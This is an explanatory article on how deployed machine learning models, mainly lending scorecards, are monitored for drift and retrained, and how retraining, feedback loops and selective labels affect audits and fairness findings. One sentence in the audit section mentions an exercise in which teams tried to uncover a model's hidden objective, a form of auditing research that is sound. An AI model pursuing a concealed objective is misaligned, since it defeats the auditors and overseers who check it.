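# Post-deployment monitoring and retraining of machine learning systems and their effect on auditability

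## How deployed models are monitored and retrained, and what an audit needs

A machine learning model is a rule for prediction that a program derives from past examples. Banks use models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and employers to rank applicants. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from examples of text, and most customers use them as a service that runs on the developer's machines. Because the examples come from the past, a model that performs well at release may not perform well a year later. Organisations therefore keep measuring a model's performance after release. When performance worsens, or on a fixed schedule, they retrain the model (fit all or part of it again on newer data) or replace it.

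*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), defines monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. This includes checks on security, legal compliance and effects on society. The usual reason to retrain, though, comes from functionality monitoring, the report's term for checking whether the system still works as intended.

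Regulators, customers and the people a model is used to judge also want some assurance, which an audit may provide. An auditor examines the model as it stands on a certain date, but the organisation keeps changing it afterwards.

### A loan, a score and a year of waiting

A credit scorecard is a simple statistical model that adds up points for an applicant's income, debts and recent credit enquiries, and turns the total into a probability of default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) defines default for such scorecards as missing three payments within a twelve-month cycle. Suppose a lender receives an application in January, the scorecard returns 4%, and the lender grants the loan because the score is below its 10% cut-off. A careful lender logs the inputs exactly as the model received them, along with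 the score, the cut-off, the decision, the time and an identifier for the model version. The identifier takes almost no effort to record at the time but can be very hard to reconstruct later.

Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that if the lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it should expect five defaults, but it can count them only after twelve months. Machine learning practitioners call the true outcome a label, and the time between a prediction and its outcome the label delay. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection.

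Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether an applicant refused a loan would have repaid it. Most lenders' repayment records therefore cover only people whom an earlier model or loan officer approved. Refused applicants differ from accepted ones, so a lender cannot assume that the two groups behave alike. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) fills part of the gap by guessing some of the missing outcomes. A separate, simpler model scores the refused applicants, and the method infers outcomes only for those with the highest or lowest predicted risk.

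### Covariate shift and concept drift

While the lender waits, its customers and the economy change. Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. Drift, in the definition that Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give, is a difference between the joint distribution at one time and at a later time:

$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_{t+w}(X,Y)$$

The joint distribution factors into $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how common each type of applicant is and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely that type is to default. Any drift must be a change in one or both factors.

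*Covariate shift* is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the lender opens an online channel and younger people apply, but a 25-year-old with a given income and debts is exactly as risky as before. *Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, such as when interest rates rise and the same income and debts now go with more defaults. Khan and Sadaoui, like much of the literature, call both kinds "concept drift" and distinguish them as "virtual" and "real", respectively. Either can happen suddenly, develop over months, or recur seasonally.

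Covariate shift can still hurt a model, since the lender's original data may have included few young borrowers and the scorecard may be poor for them. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, argues that concept drift calls for retraining, whereas covariate shift calls for reweighting the data, adjusting thresholds or collecting more examples of the new kind. On a simulated stream where only the inputs changed, retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. On another stream, where the rule linking inputs to outcomes had changed, retraining raised it from 0.604 to 0.862. To choose the next step, the operator therefore most needs to know which kind of change occurred, and an alarm that only signals a change doesn't provide this. Models can also fail without obvious drift. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*,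 found models that decayed on data with little visible drift.

### What the lender can watch in the meantime

The lender can watch inputs, outputs or outcomes.

Inputs are available immediately, so a monitor that compares this month's applicants with those in the development data detects covariate shift within weeks. It cannot measure $P(Y \mid X)$, however, because it does not use the outcomes, $Y$.

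Outputs, meaning the scores and the approval rate, are also available immediately, and they combine many inputs into the one number the lender acts on. But with a fixed model each score is a function of the inputs, so if the mix of applicants is stable, the distribution of scores is stable too, even if the borrowers' ability to pay has changed. Some tools estimate accuracy from the scores themselves. If the model gives a borrower a 5% risk, the tool counts a 5% chance that the answer "will repay" is wrong. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that this is circular, because the estimate holds only while the stated probabilities match real frequencies. Concept drift breaks that match, so the tool typically overstates performance when the lender most needs an accurate estimate.

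Only outcomes reveal concept drift directly, and they arrive late. In Oda's simulation, the monitor detected the changed rule about 1,300 examples after the change when labels were immediate, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Detection was delayed by as much as the labels were, while detection of covariate shift, which needs no labels, did not slow down. Errors also rise when unfamiliar applicants arrive, so an operator cannot tell from an error count which kind of drift caused them.

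How badly monitoring can fail depends on the field. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) models a system that predicts whether patients will seek mental-health treatment. Statistical tests on the three most influential inputs detected nothing as the model got worse. The simulation also included a detector set to fire when precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, it fired soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for that outcome, it had still not fired when the simulation ended.

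### The population stability index

Banks do most of their early warning on inputs and scores, and the most common tool is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts an attribute into bins, say income bands. Let $q_j$ be the share of customers in bin $j$ when the lender built the scorecard and $P_j$ the share today. Then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{P_j}{q_j}\right)$$

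Suppose there are two bins, and the split moves from 50/50 to 60/40. The growing bin contributes $0.1 \times \ln 1.2 \approx 0.018$ and the shrinking bin contributes $-0.1 \times \ln 0.8 \approx 0.022$, so the index is about 0.04. By the rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues report, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one, so the lender does nothing. The alarm is coarse, since an even split has to become roughly 74/26 before a two-bin index reaches 0.25.

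The cut-offs have little statistical basis. They stay the same regardless of the number of customers or bins, and the index becomes infinite if a bin that used to hold customers empties. A conventional significance test is too sensitive when there are many customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which a shift from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5 among 100,000 customers produces a p-value of 0.15%, though no lender would rebuild a scorecard over so small a change. They also describe a false alarm that no such index can rule out. If a new company enters the market and runs a credit enquiry on everybody, every file shows one more enquiry and every applicant looks riskier, even though nobody's risk has changed.

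A worse failure occurs when the stability index misses a drop in accuracy. For example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers, 500 with a steady salary and 500 with irregular income. It lends to all of them and uses its model only to set the size of the loan. The model predicts "repay" for the salaried borrowers and "default" for the rest. When the lender built the model, 50 of the salaried borrowers and 300 of the others defaulted, so the model was right 450 + 300 = 750 times, an accuracy of 75%. The next year's borrowers are again split 500 and 500, so every term in the index's sum is zero, and so is the index. The model also gives the same predictions in the same proportions. But local employers have begun to lay people off some months after they borrow, and 200 of the salaried borrowers default, while 300 of the others default as before. The model is now right 300 + 300 = 600 times. Its accuracy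 has fallen to 60% while the index is still zero, so the lender learns of the problem only when borrowers stop paying.

Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, using a model fitted to 2008 data. In one condition, Solozobov left the applicants' data alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of a growing share of loans, up to a quarter of them. Four label-free monitors, including the PSI, returned exactly the same values as before. As Solozobov acknowledges, this was guaranteed because none of the monitors uses outcomes. The results on the unaltered data matter more in practice. The PSI of the inputs exceeded 0.5 in every year from 2009 to 2018, so a lender that kept the 2008 reference would have had ten years of continuous alarms and could not have told from them whether the relation between applicants and defaults had changed.

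### Who decides when the model changes

Google Cloud's documentation, *MLOps*, describes the standard arrangement. The operator tracks the model's live performance and summary statistics of the data, and sends a notification or restores an earlier version when these values deviate from expectations. Organisations differ in what triggers an update.

- **Scheduled retraining** follows the calendar. The lender refits every January whatever the monitors show.
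- **Alarm-triggered retraining** waits for a signal. *When to Retrain* (2026) separates policies that react to a rise in errors from policies that react to a drift detector; label delay holds up the former and can leave the latter blind.
- **Continuous learning** dispenses with the alarm. The model adjusts to each new example or batch, on the assumption that drift may occur at any time. There is then no long-lived version at all, only a succession of states.
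- **Replacement by a supplier** takes the decision away from the user. A bank that buys a scorecard, or builds on a hosted language model, receives changes on the supplier's timetable, sometimes under an unchanged name. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on listed rapid vendor releases among their difficulties.

Fixed retraining schedules and fixed alarm thresholds are both common. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) criticises both as brittle, because a setting that suits one period triggers too many updates or too few in another. The lender can refit the model on a sliding window of recent loans, discarding the rest, or on the full history. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts these two options. A window lets the model adapt faster but leaves fewer defaults to learn from.

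Whatever triggers a refit, it can use only outcomes that have matured. The credit benchmark *PaMIR* (2026) applies this rule. When application $t$ arrives, the most recent $L$ outcomes are still open, so the model may train only on the loans before those $L$. For the lender, a scorecard refitted in January 2026 "on the latest data" was trained on loans granted up to January 2025, so it may already be out of date when it goes live. The benchmark also ties refits to the number of defaults observed, so a loan book with a 3% default rate gets far fewer refits per loan than one with a 40% rate.

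*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off, weighing the cost of retraining and the risk of deploying a new model against the consequences of the mistakes the old one would keep making.

### Old answers and new answers

Before release, the lender compares the candidate with the current version, often by running the candidate in shadow mode. Both versions score every live application, but only the current version's scores are used for decisions. The *disagreement rate*, which much of the literature calls churn, is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different answers. A *negative flip* is an input that the current version gets right and the candidate gets wrong; a *positive flip* is the reverse.

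Average accuracy reveals surprisingly little about either. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, take an old model that is right 90% of the time and a new one that is right 91% of the time. In the mildest case the new model repeats every correct answer and fixes one error in a hundred. In the harshest case the two never err on the same person. For 100 borrowers and a yes-or-no prediction, the extremes look like this:

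| Old answer | New answer | Mildest update | Harshest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 81 |
| Right | Wrong (negative flip) | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right (positive flip) | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 0 |
| **Disagreement rate** | | **1%** | **19%** |

The overall improvement is one point in both columns. In the right-hand column, nine people who used to receive a correct decision now receive a wrong one. Some may be applicants who would have got a loan last month but are refused this month, even though the new model is better on average.

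Two versions of a model can disagree even when they are trained on the same data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training images but different random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. The negative flip rate, which is the share of images that the first classifier got right and the second got wrong, would be about 5.2% if the flips split evenly. Any refit, even an unnecessary one, can therefore change who is affected by the errors.

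In credit, the lender can also compute the disagreement rate sooner than it can count negative flips. The disagreement rate takes an afternoon because it needs no outcomes, while negative flips can only be counted once outcomes are known. If the old version approves a borrower whom the candidate would refuse, the lender sees within a year whether the refusal would have been a mistake. If the old version refuses someone whom the candidate would approve, there is no loan and therefore no outcome, so the lender can't see the candidate's potentially expensive errors until the candidate is making decisions.

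So the lender releases the new version without knowing its full effect, perhaps to a fraction of applicants at first, and keeps the old checkpoint (the saved state of the model) in case it has to go back. Rollback quickly restores the old rule if somebody stored the old version together with its settings. However, it does not undo the loans granted under the new version, and the old rule may no longer be accurate because the borrowers have changed.

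### What an auditor has to be able to establish

An *audit* is an independent assessment of an identified system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. *Auditability* is how well an outsider can establish what a system did, which version did it, and whether it met a standard. Monitoring uses some of the same methods as auditing, but the lender monitors for itself and may change the target whenever it likes.

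Banking comes closest to having a worked-out practice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to be objective about it and the standing to get it changed. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI. It mainly concerns a bank's own control of its models, so it provides most, but not all, of what an outside auditor would want.

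An auditor has to know which fitted weights, cut-off and input preparation were in force for the decisions under examination. The name "the lender's scorecard" does not specify these, so the auditor needs the version identifier in the log. An inventory of models, which the Federal Reserve describes as common practice in the industry, helps only if its entries distinguish versions. Lineage, the record that links a version to its data, code and settings, lets the auditor check that the model is what the lender claims.

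An auditor also needs a standard set before the results are in, such as a maximum error or a limit on the difference in refusal rates between groups of equally creditworthy applicants. Without one, the auditor can describe the scorecard but has no basis for failing it.

How much access an audit needs depends on the question. Logs and known outcomes may be enough to measure an error rate, but other questions require more. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Suppliers often withhold such material. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or method, but still expects the bank to validate and monitor the product.

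Finally, audit evidence has to stay true long enough to be useful. The *temporal validity* of an audit result is the period during which it still describes the system in use, and retraining can end that period immediately. Suppose that in March an auditor confirms that the model in the layoffs example is 75% accurate and that its errors fall evenly on men and women. By the following year, accuracy has fallen to 60%. The lender refits the model, and accuracy recovers to 72%. The lender has acted responsibly, and customers are better off on average. But the finding about men and women applies to a version no longer in use, and nobody has checked whether the new version's errors also fall evenly.

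Freezing the model would not have kept the audit valid either. The March accuracy figure depended on both the model and the population of borrowers, so it stopped applying when the borrowers changed, even though the weights were still the same. A freeze does allow a returning auditor to test the same model again. The lender therefore has to choose between a model it can repair and one for which old findings might still hold. Label delay makes this choice harder. If the lender refits the model every quarter and loan outcomes take twelve months, a version's fourth successor is due by the time the outcomes of its first loans are known.

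## The theory of retraining on data the model has influenced

A model often helps to change the data, unlike in the layoffs example, where the borrowers changed for reasons unrelated to the scorecard. If a lender charges more interest to applicants with poor scores, the higher payments push some of them into default, and the lender then refits the scorecard on those defaults. In a *feedback loop* like this, a model's outputs influence the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Doctors create one when they treat patients whom a risk score flags, and so do companies that train language models on users' ratings.

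The lender influences its data in two ways. Its interest rates affect whether people repay, and when it refuses someone a loan, it can't observe whether that person would have repaid it. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt formalized a model's effect on outcomes in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. Farina and Perdomo review and extend the framework in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). In this framework, the data distribution $D(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, the parameters of the model in use, whereas textbook machine learning assumes the distribution is fixed. A different credit scorecard would therefore lead to different applicants and different defaults.

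Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly model $\theta$ predicts example $z$. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that the stable model produced:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

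A model is stable if refitting it on data collected while it was in use gives the same model back. This test keeps the data fixed, as an analyst does when refitting a scorecard on last year's loans. Finding an optimal model requires accounting for how the data would change under each candidate.

The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a visible mark, $x$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The model forecasts a chance of heads of $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the true chance is

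$$\Pr(\text{heads}\mid x) = \tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

Here $\mu$ is the base effect of the mark, and the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.25$, and the initial forecast is 50% for every coin ($\theta=0$), coins marked $+1$ land heads 60% of the time, so the first refit sets $\theta=0.1$. But a forecast of 60% raises the true rate to 62.5%, so the next refit gives $\theta=0.125$, and the one after that gives about 0.131. The sequence converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, about 0.133.

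The average squared loss of a model on the data it has influenced is $\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$. This loss is lowest at $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.2$, a value that retraining never reaches.

| Deployed $\theta$ | Forecast, coins marked +1 | Heads observed | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.233 |
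| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The optimal model has the lower loss even though its forecasts are five points off, because more extreme forecasts make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the loss and doesn't mean that the model should be used. A lender, for example, could cut its prediction error by setting terms so harsh that its risky borrowers were nearly certain to default.

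### Why a monitor reports no fault

Suppose a monitor uses only data produced under the current model. At the stable point, the forecast and the observed rate are both 63.3%. The data no longer shift between refits, so a drift alarm does not trigger, and a challenger model fitted to the same records is identical to the current one. The advantage of $\theta=0.2$ would appear only in data generated under that model, which nobody has collected. If the operator deployed this optimal model, the monitor would show forecasts five points too high, and refits triggered by the alarm would lower $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.15, then to 0.1375, and so on back to the stable point.

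This does little harm in the coin example, but it can do much more in other systems. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be fully calibrated (its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) and still have the highest performative loss of any available model. For example, if forecasts fulfil themselves completely, so that an event happens with exactly the probability forecast, a forecast of 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but has a squared loss of 0.25. Forecasts of 0% or 100% would have no loss.

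A stable score can also mislead the people who act on it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the assessed risk. The score might settle at 30%. The doctors respond with a mild treatment, the patient's risk stays at 30%, and the outcomes match the score. But the doctors needed to know the untreated risk of 50% to decide how strongly to treat.

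### When repeated retraining settles

In the coin example, each refit cut the distance to the stable point to a quarter of what it had been. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges in the same way whenever three quantities are in the right proportion:

- **Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$.** If the operator changes the parameters by a distance $d$, the distribution of the data moves by at most $\varepsilon d$.
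- **Smoothness, $\beta$.** If a data point moves by a distance $d$, the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta d$.
- **Strong convexity, $\gamma$.** The loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl with a single lowest point, and its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from there.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$. If two deployed models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their loss functions differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ at any point. Because the loss functions steepen at rate $\gamma$, their minima are at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1, so repeated refitting converges to the same model from any starting point.

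The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three conditions fails. Other guarantees may fail too. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the ratio that governs convergence also determines whether an operator can attach valid error margins to the predictions once retraining has settled.

Real systems often break the sensitivity condition because people act on cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold, so a tiny change in the model can sharply alter a student's prospects. In the simplest case, the model forecasts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast exceeds one half and 1 otherwise.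 An operator who refits on the latest outcome gets 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo call the old restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" in a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

The basic theorem also assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution and that people respond only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) drops the second assumption. Applicants react to the whole history of a bank's criteria, and some groups learn of a new rule sooner than others, so the data can keep shifting even if the bank redeploys the same model. A lender that waits twelve months for outcomes is likely to refit before applicants have finished adjusting.

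### Mixtures, penalties and the trail of old versions

Farina and Perdomo remove the sensitivity condition by having the operator keep a set of model versions and draw one at random for each decision. They prove that a stable mixture of versions exists however people respond, and that ordinary learning methods find one. The method only needs to have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In the example that alternated for ever, an operator who refits on all the outcomes so far, instead of just the latest, gets a stable mixture of versions that switch between one half and values just above it.

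Because the operator chooses a model at random from a mixture, two applicants with identical files may get different answers. Finding the mixture can also take a long time. Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of deployments needed to roughly $d\log(1/\text{tolerance})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and showed that no method can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a scorecard with 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01 needs about 90 deployments, which would take more than twenty years at one refit a quarter. They also showed that when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, the operator can average the parameters of their mixture into a single stable model.

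Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps the single model and adds a penalty on large predictions. In that analysis, the expected outcome is a stable signal $s(x)$, which does not depend on the model, plus $b$ times the current prediction. The coin example has this form, with $b=0.25$. Without a penalty, retraining diverges once $b$ exceeds 1. With a penalty of weight $\delta$, it converges as long as $b<1+\delta$ (for positive feedback), and the predictions end up proportional to the stable signal, but they may be far too small. If $b=3$ and $\delta=6$, the predictions settle at $s/4$ while the actual outcomes average $1.75s$, seven times as much. Such predictions would be adequate for a video platform that only wants to rank videos by quality, but not for a lender that needs a probability of default. The ranking may also be wrong if the strength of the feedback varies from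 person to person.

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback using the model's past versions. The coin model moved from 0.1 to 0.125 and then to 0.13125, so its steps were 0.025 and 0.00625. Their ratio is 0.25, which is the sensitivity, and $0.125-0.25\times0.1$ recovers the base effect of 0.1. From these two numbers the operator could calculate the optimum that retraining never reaches. The method requires three successive versions from before the model settled, because afterward the steps are zero and the ratio is undefined. An operator who has overwritten those checkpoints can no longer use it. If the economy changed between refits, the ratio mixes that change with the feedback.

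### Selective labels

All of this assumes that the operator eventually sees every outcome. Researchers call outcomes *selective labels* when earlier decisions determine which ones the operator sees, as with a lender's repayment records or the crimes that police discover in the districts they patrol. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the visible and invisible errors fall on different people. A lender loses money on a bad loan and has a record of it, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant goes without the loan and no record shows that the refusal was a mistake.

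Missing outcomes also distort measures of fairness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) measures fairness using a second model's predictions of the missing outcomes, so errors in those predictions can make the fairness figures wrong.

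Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct a case with two types of loan applicant. Type A makes up 90% of applicants and type B 10%, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, which can be zero or positive. A positive weight raises type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best weight would be zero. But if it starts with any positive weight, it approves only type B. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum. The lender then has a perfect repayment record and a model that is as wrong as possible about 90% of its applicants. In this example, the lender's decisions affect only which outcomes it sees, not anyone's ability to repay.

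### The urn model of predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how selective records can steer patrols, using an urn of coloured balls with one colour for each of two districts, A and B. The mix of colours represents the system's current estimate of where crime occurs.

1. Each morning somebody draws a ball, and the police force's one officer patrols the district of that colour.
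2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, a clerk returns the ball along with another of the same colour. Otherwise only the original ball goes back.

Suppose first that the districts have equal crime rates. The mix of colours eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion of either colour from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

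Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would send the officer to B on 52.4% of days. When half the balls in the urn are B's, 52.4% of new balls are B's. But these balls raise B's share of the urn and therefore of patrols, so B's share of the next balls is higher still. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its current share of the urn. The one-point difference in crime therefore leads the officer, in the long run, to go only to B, with probability 1.

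Crimes that residents report dampen the effect, because those records arrive regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight and both follow the true rates, the paper's formula sends the officer to B on 53.6% of days, about one percentage point too many. The total runaway therefore depends on using discovered crime alone. The distortion is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when a police force has most reason to want predictions.

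The proposed correction discards some records. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the clerk drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. The remaining records amount to $0.9\times0.1$ of the crime rate in A and $0.1\times0.9$ of the rate in B, so they reflect crime instead of patrols. Survey statisticians get the same result by weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of being collected. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing system, in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland. If patrols were split between the two districts with the most recorded incidents in proportion to crime, the busier one would have received 56.7% of them. PredPol's allocations varied widely from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around that share, with a lot of noise, once it was applied.

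Some of that noise comes from the method itself, which in the 90/10 case discards 82% of discovered crimes if the districts have equal crime rates. The correction also requires officers to visit every district sometimes, and it assumes that they discover crime at the true rate. If they record more offences in one district for the same behaviour, the corrected data still contain that bias, which continues to affect the district's residents.

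### Held-out groups, exploration and causal adjustment

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose breaking the loop by holding out a random group of people who get no score, and refitting the model only on them. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women with high scores take aspirin, so fewer of them fall ill. An analyst who refits the model on their records will underestimate the danger of their risk factors, and similar women may then get scores too low for aspirin to be recommended. The held-out women receive the usual care without a score, so their outcomes reflect the risk that a doctor needs to know.

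For a health service with 400,000 pregnancies between refits, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that holding out about 10,300 women (2.6%) keeps the total number of cases lowest. Doctors choose less accurately which of the held-out women should take aspirin, and the paper's figures suggest something like 20 extra cases among them, with a wide margin of error. The researchers defend the method on the grounds that every alternative makes the score less accurate for everyone, but they accept that it is ruled out where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. An analyst can't replace the held-out group with patients who received a score but no treatment, since those patients went untreated partly because of their scores. Doctors may also learn the score's patterns and apply them to the held-out group, which would spoil the comparison.

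For a lender, the equivalent is exploration, which means approving some applicants the scorecard would reject, chosen at random with known probability. When these loans fail, the lender loses money and the borrowers are harmed too. If LendingClub had approved 1% of the 337,277 applications it rejected in 2012, and a third of those loans had failed, more than 1,100 people would have ended up with a debt they couldn't pay and a default on their record. Random patrols also expose residents to stops that the model would not have prompted, and leave other districts with less police coverage.

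A gentler experiment randomly assigns applications to loan officers with or without AI advice. D'Amour explains that this shows which arrangement classifies applicants better, even though the outcomes of refused applicants remain unknown. The experiment can't show how well the AI would do alone, because the AI might approve people whom the officers in both groups refuse. Some applicants still get a different decision because of the group they were assigned to.

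Causal adjustment does not require experimenting on people, but it relies on assumptions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome, so an analyst can try to estimate its effect separately. This is hard with one fixed model, because any two borrowers with the same inputs also have the same score. Records from several versions of the model help if little else changed between versions.

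*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the conditions for an exact answer when outcomes are missing. Among people with the same recorded details, approval must be unrelated to whether they would have repaid, and every kind of applicant must have had a real chance of approval. Loan officers and judges break the first condition whenever they act on something they noticed but did not write down. If the adjustment for missing outcomes is wrong, it harms refused applicants, who have no repayment record to show the error.

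Strict cut-offs break the condition about chances of approval. In the LendingClub data for 2012 that *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines, 180,903 of 390,644 applications had a credit score below 660, and the company issued no loans to any of them. No weighting scheme can provide information about defaults in that 46%, because the group has no loans to weight. Of the 53,367 loans that LendingClub did issue, 8,644 defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89% if the company had approved every application.

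Valdrighi and colleagues' refitting method accounts for not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. For each refused applicant, the lender specifies a range for the probability of repayment, and the refit minimises an upper bound on the loss over that range. In a simulated lending market, this gave results close to retraining with every outcome known. Their limit on how far one refit can stray grows with the share of applicants refused and the width of the ranges. LendingClub refused 86% of applicants, so for a similar lender the limit is too loose to be of much use unless the lender already knows enough about the people it refuses to set narrow ranges.

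## The theory of what an audit still proves after an update

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a lender's scorecard approves 54% of men and 50% of women, a gap of four points. In April the lender refits the scorecard, so the finding now describes a model no longer in use. The auditor can still use it to learn something about the new version, because the share of applicants on whom the two versions disagree limits how far the gap can have moved.

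### A bound from the disagreement rate

The lender runs both versions of the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the two versions give different decisions for 3% of each group. So neither group's approval rate can have changed by more than three percentage points. In the worst case, every changed decision about a man is a new approval and every changed decision about a woman is a new refusal, which raises men's approval rate by six points relative to women's.

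| | Old approvals | New approvals | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 540 | 570 | 30 |
| 1,000 women | 500 | 470 | 30 |
| All 2,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 60 |
| **Gap** | **4 points** | **10 points** | |

If the audited gap is $g$, and the old and new models decide differently for a share $d_A$ of one group and $d_B$ of the other, the new gap is at most $g + d_A + d_B$. The lender can calculate this bound on the day of the refit.

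Both versions approve 1,040 people, so the approval rate is unchanged. If all 60 people with changed decisions would repay, accuracy is unchanged too, because the new version correctly approves 30 men the old one rejected and wrongly rejects 30 women the old one approved. A lender that tracks only these two measures would miss that the gap had more than doubled.

Anyone who has both sets of answers and knows each applicant's sex can compute the new gap directly, so the bound is more useful as a condition set in advance. In March the auditor can state that the gap will stay within 10 points for any later version that disagrees with the audited one on at most 3% of each group. The lender then knows how much the model's answers may change before the finding lapses.

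The condition has to hold within each group. If the 2,000 applicants were 1,800 men and 200 women, a 3% overall disagreement rate would mean 60 changed decisions. All 60 could concern women, which would be 30% of the women and enough to widen the gap by 30 points. The bound is also much weaker for error rates. If 10% of a group would default, changes affecting 3% of the group could all fall on the would-be defaulters and move the share of them who get a loan by 30 points. If the mix of applicants has changed since March, the lender needs the old checkpoint so it can run the old version on current applicants and measure a new starting gap.

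### Updates that preserve the audited property

A low disagreement rate keeps the gap close to its audited value, but a new version could change 40% of all decisions without changing the gap. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask which updates leave the gap unchanged and how much data an auditor needs to identify them.

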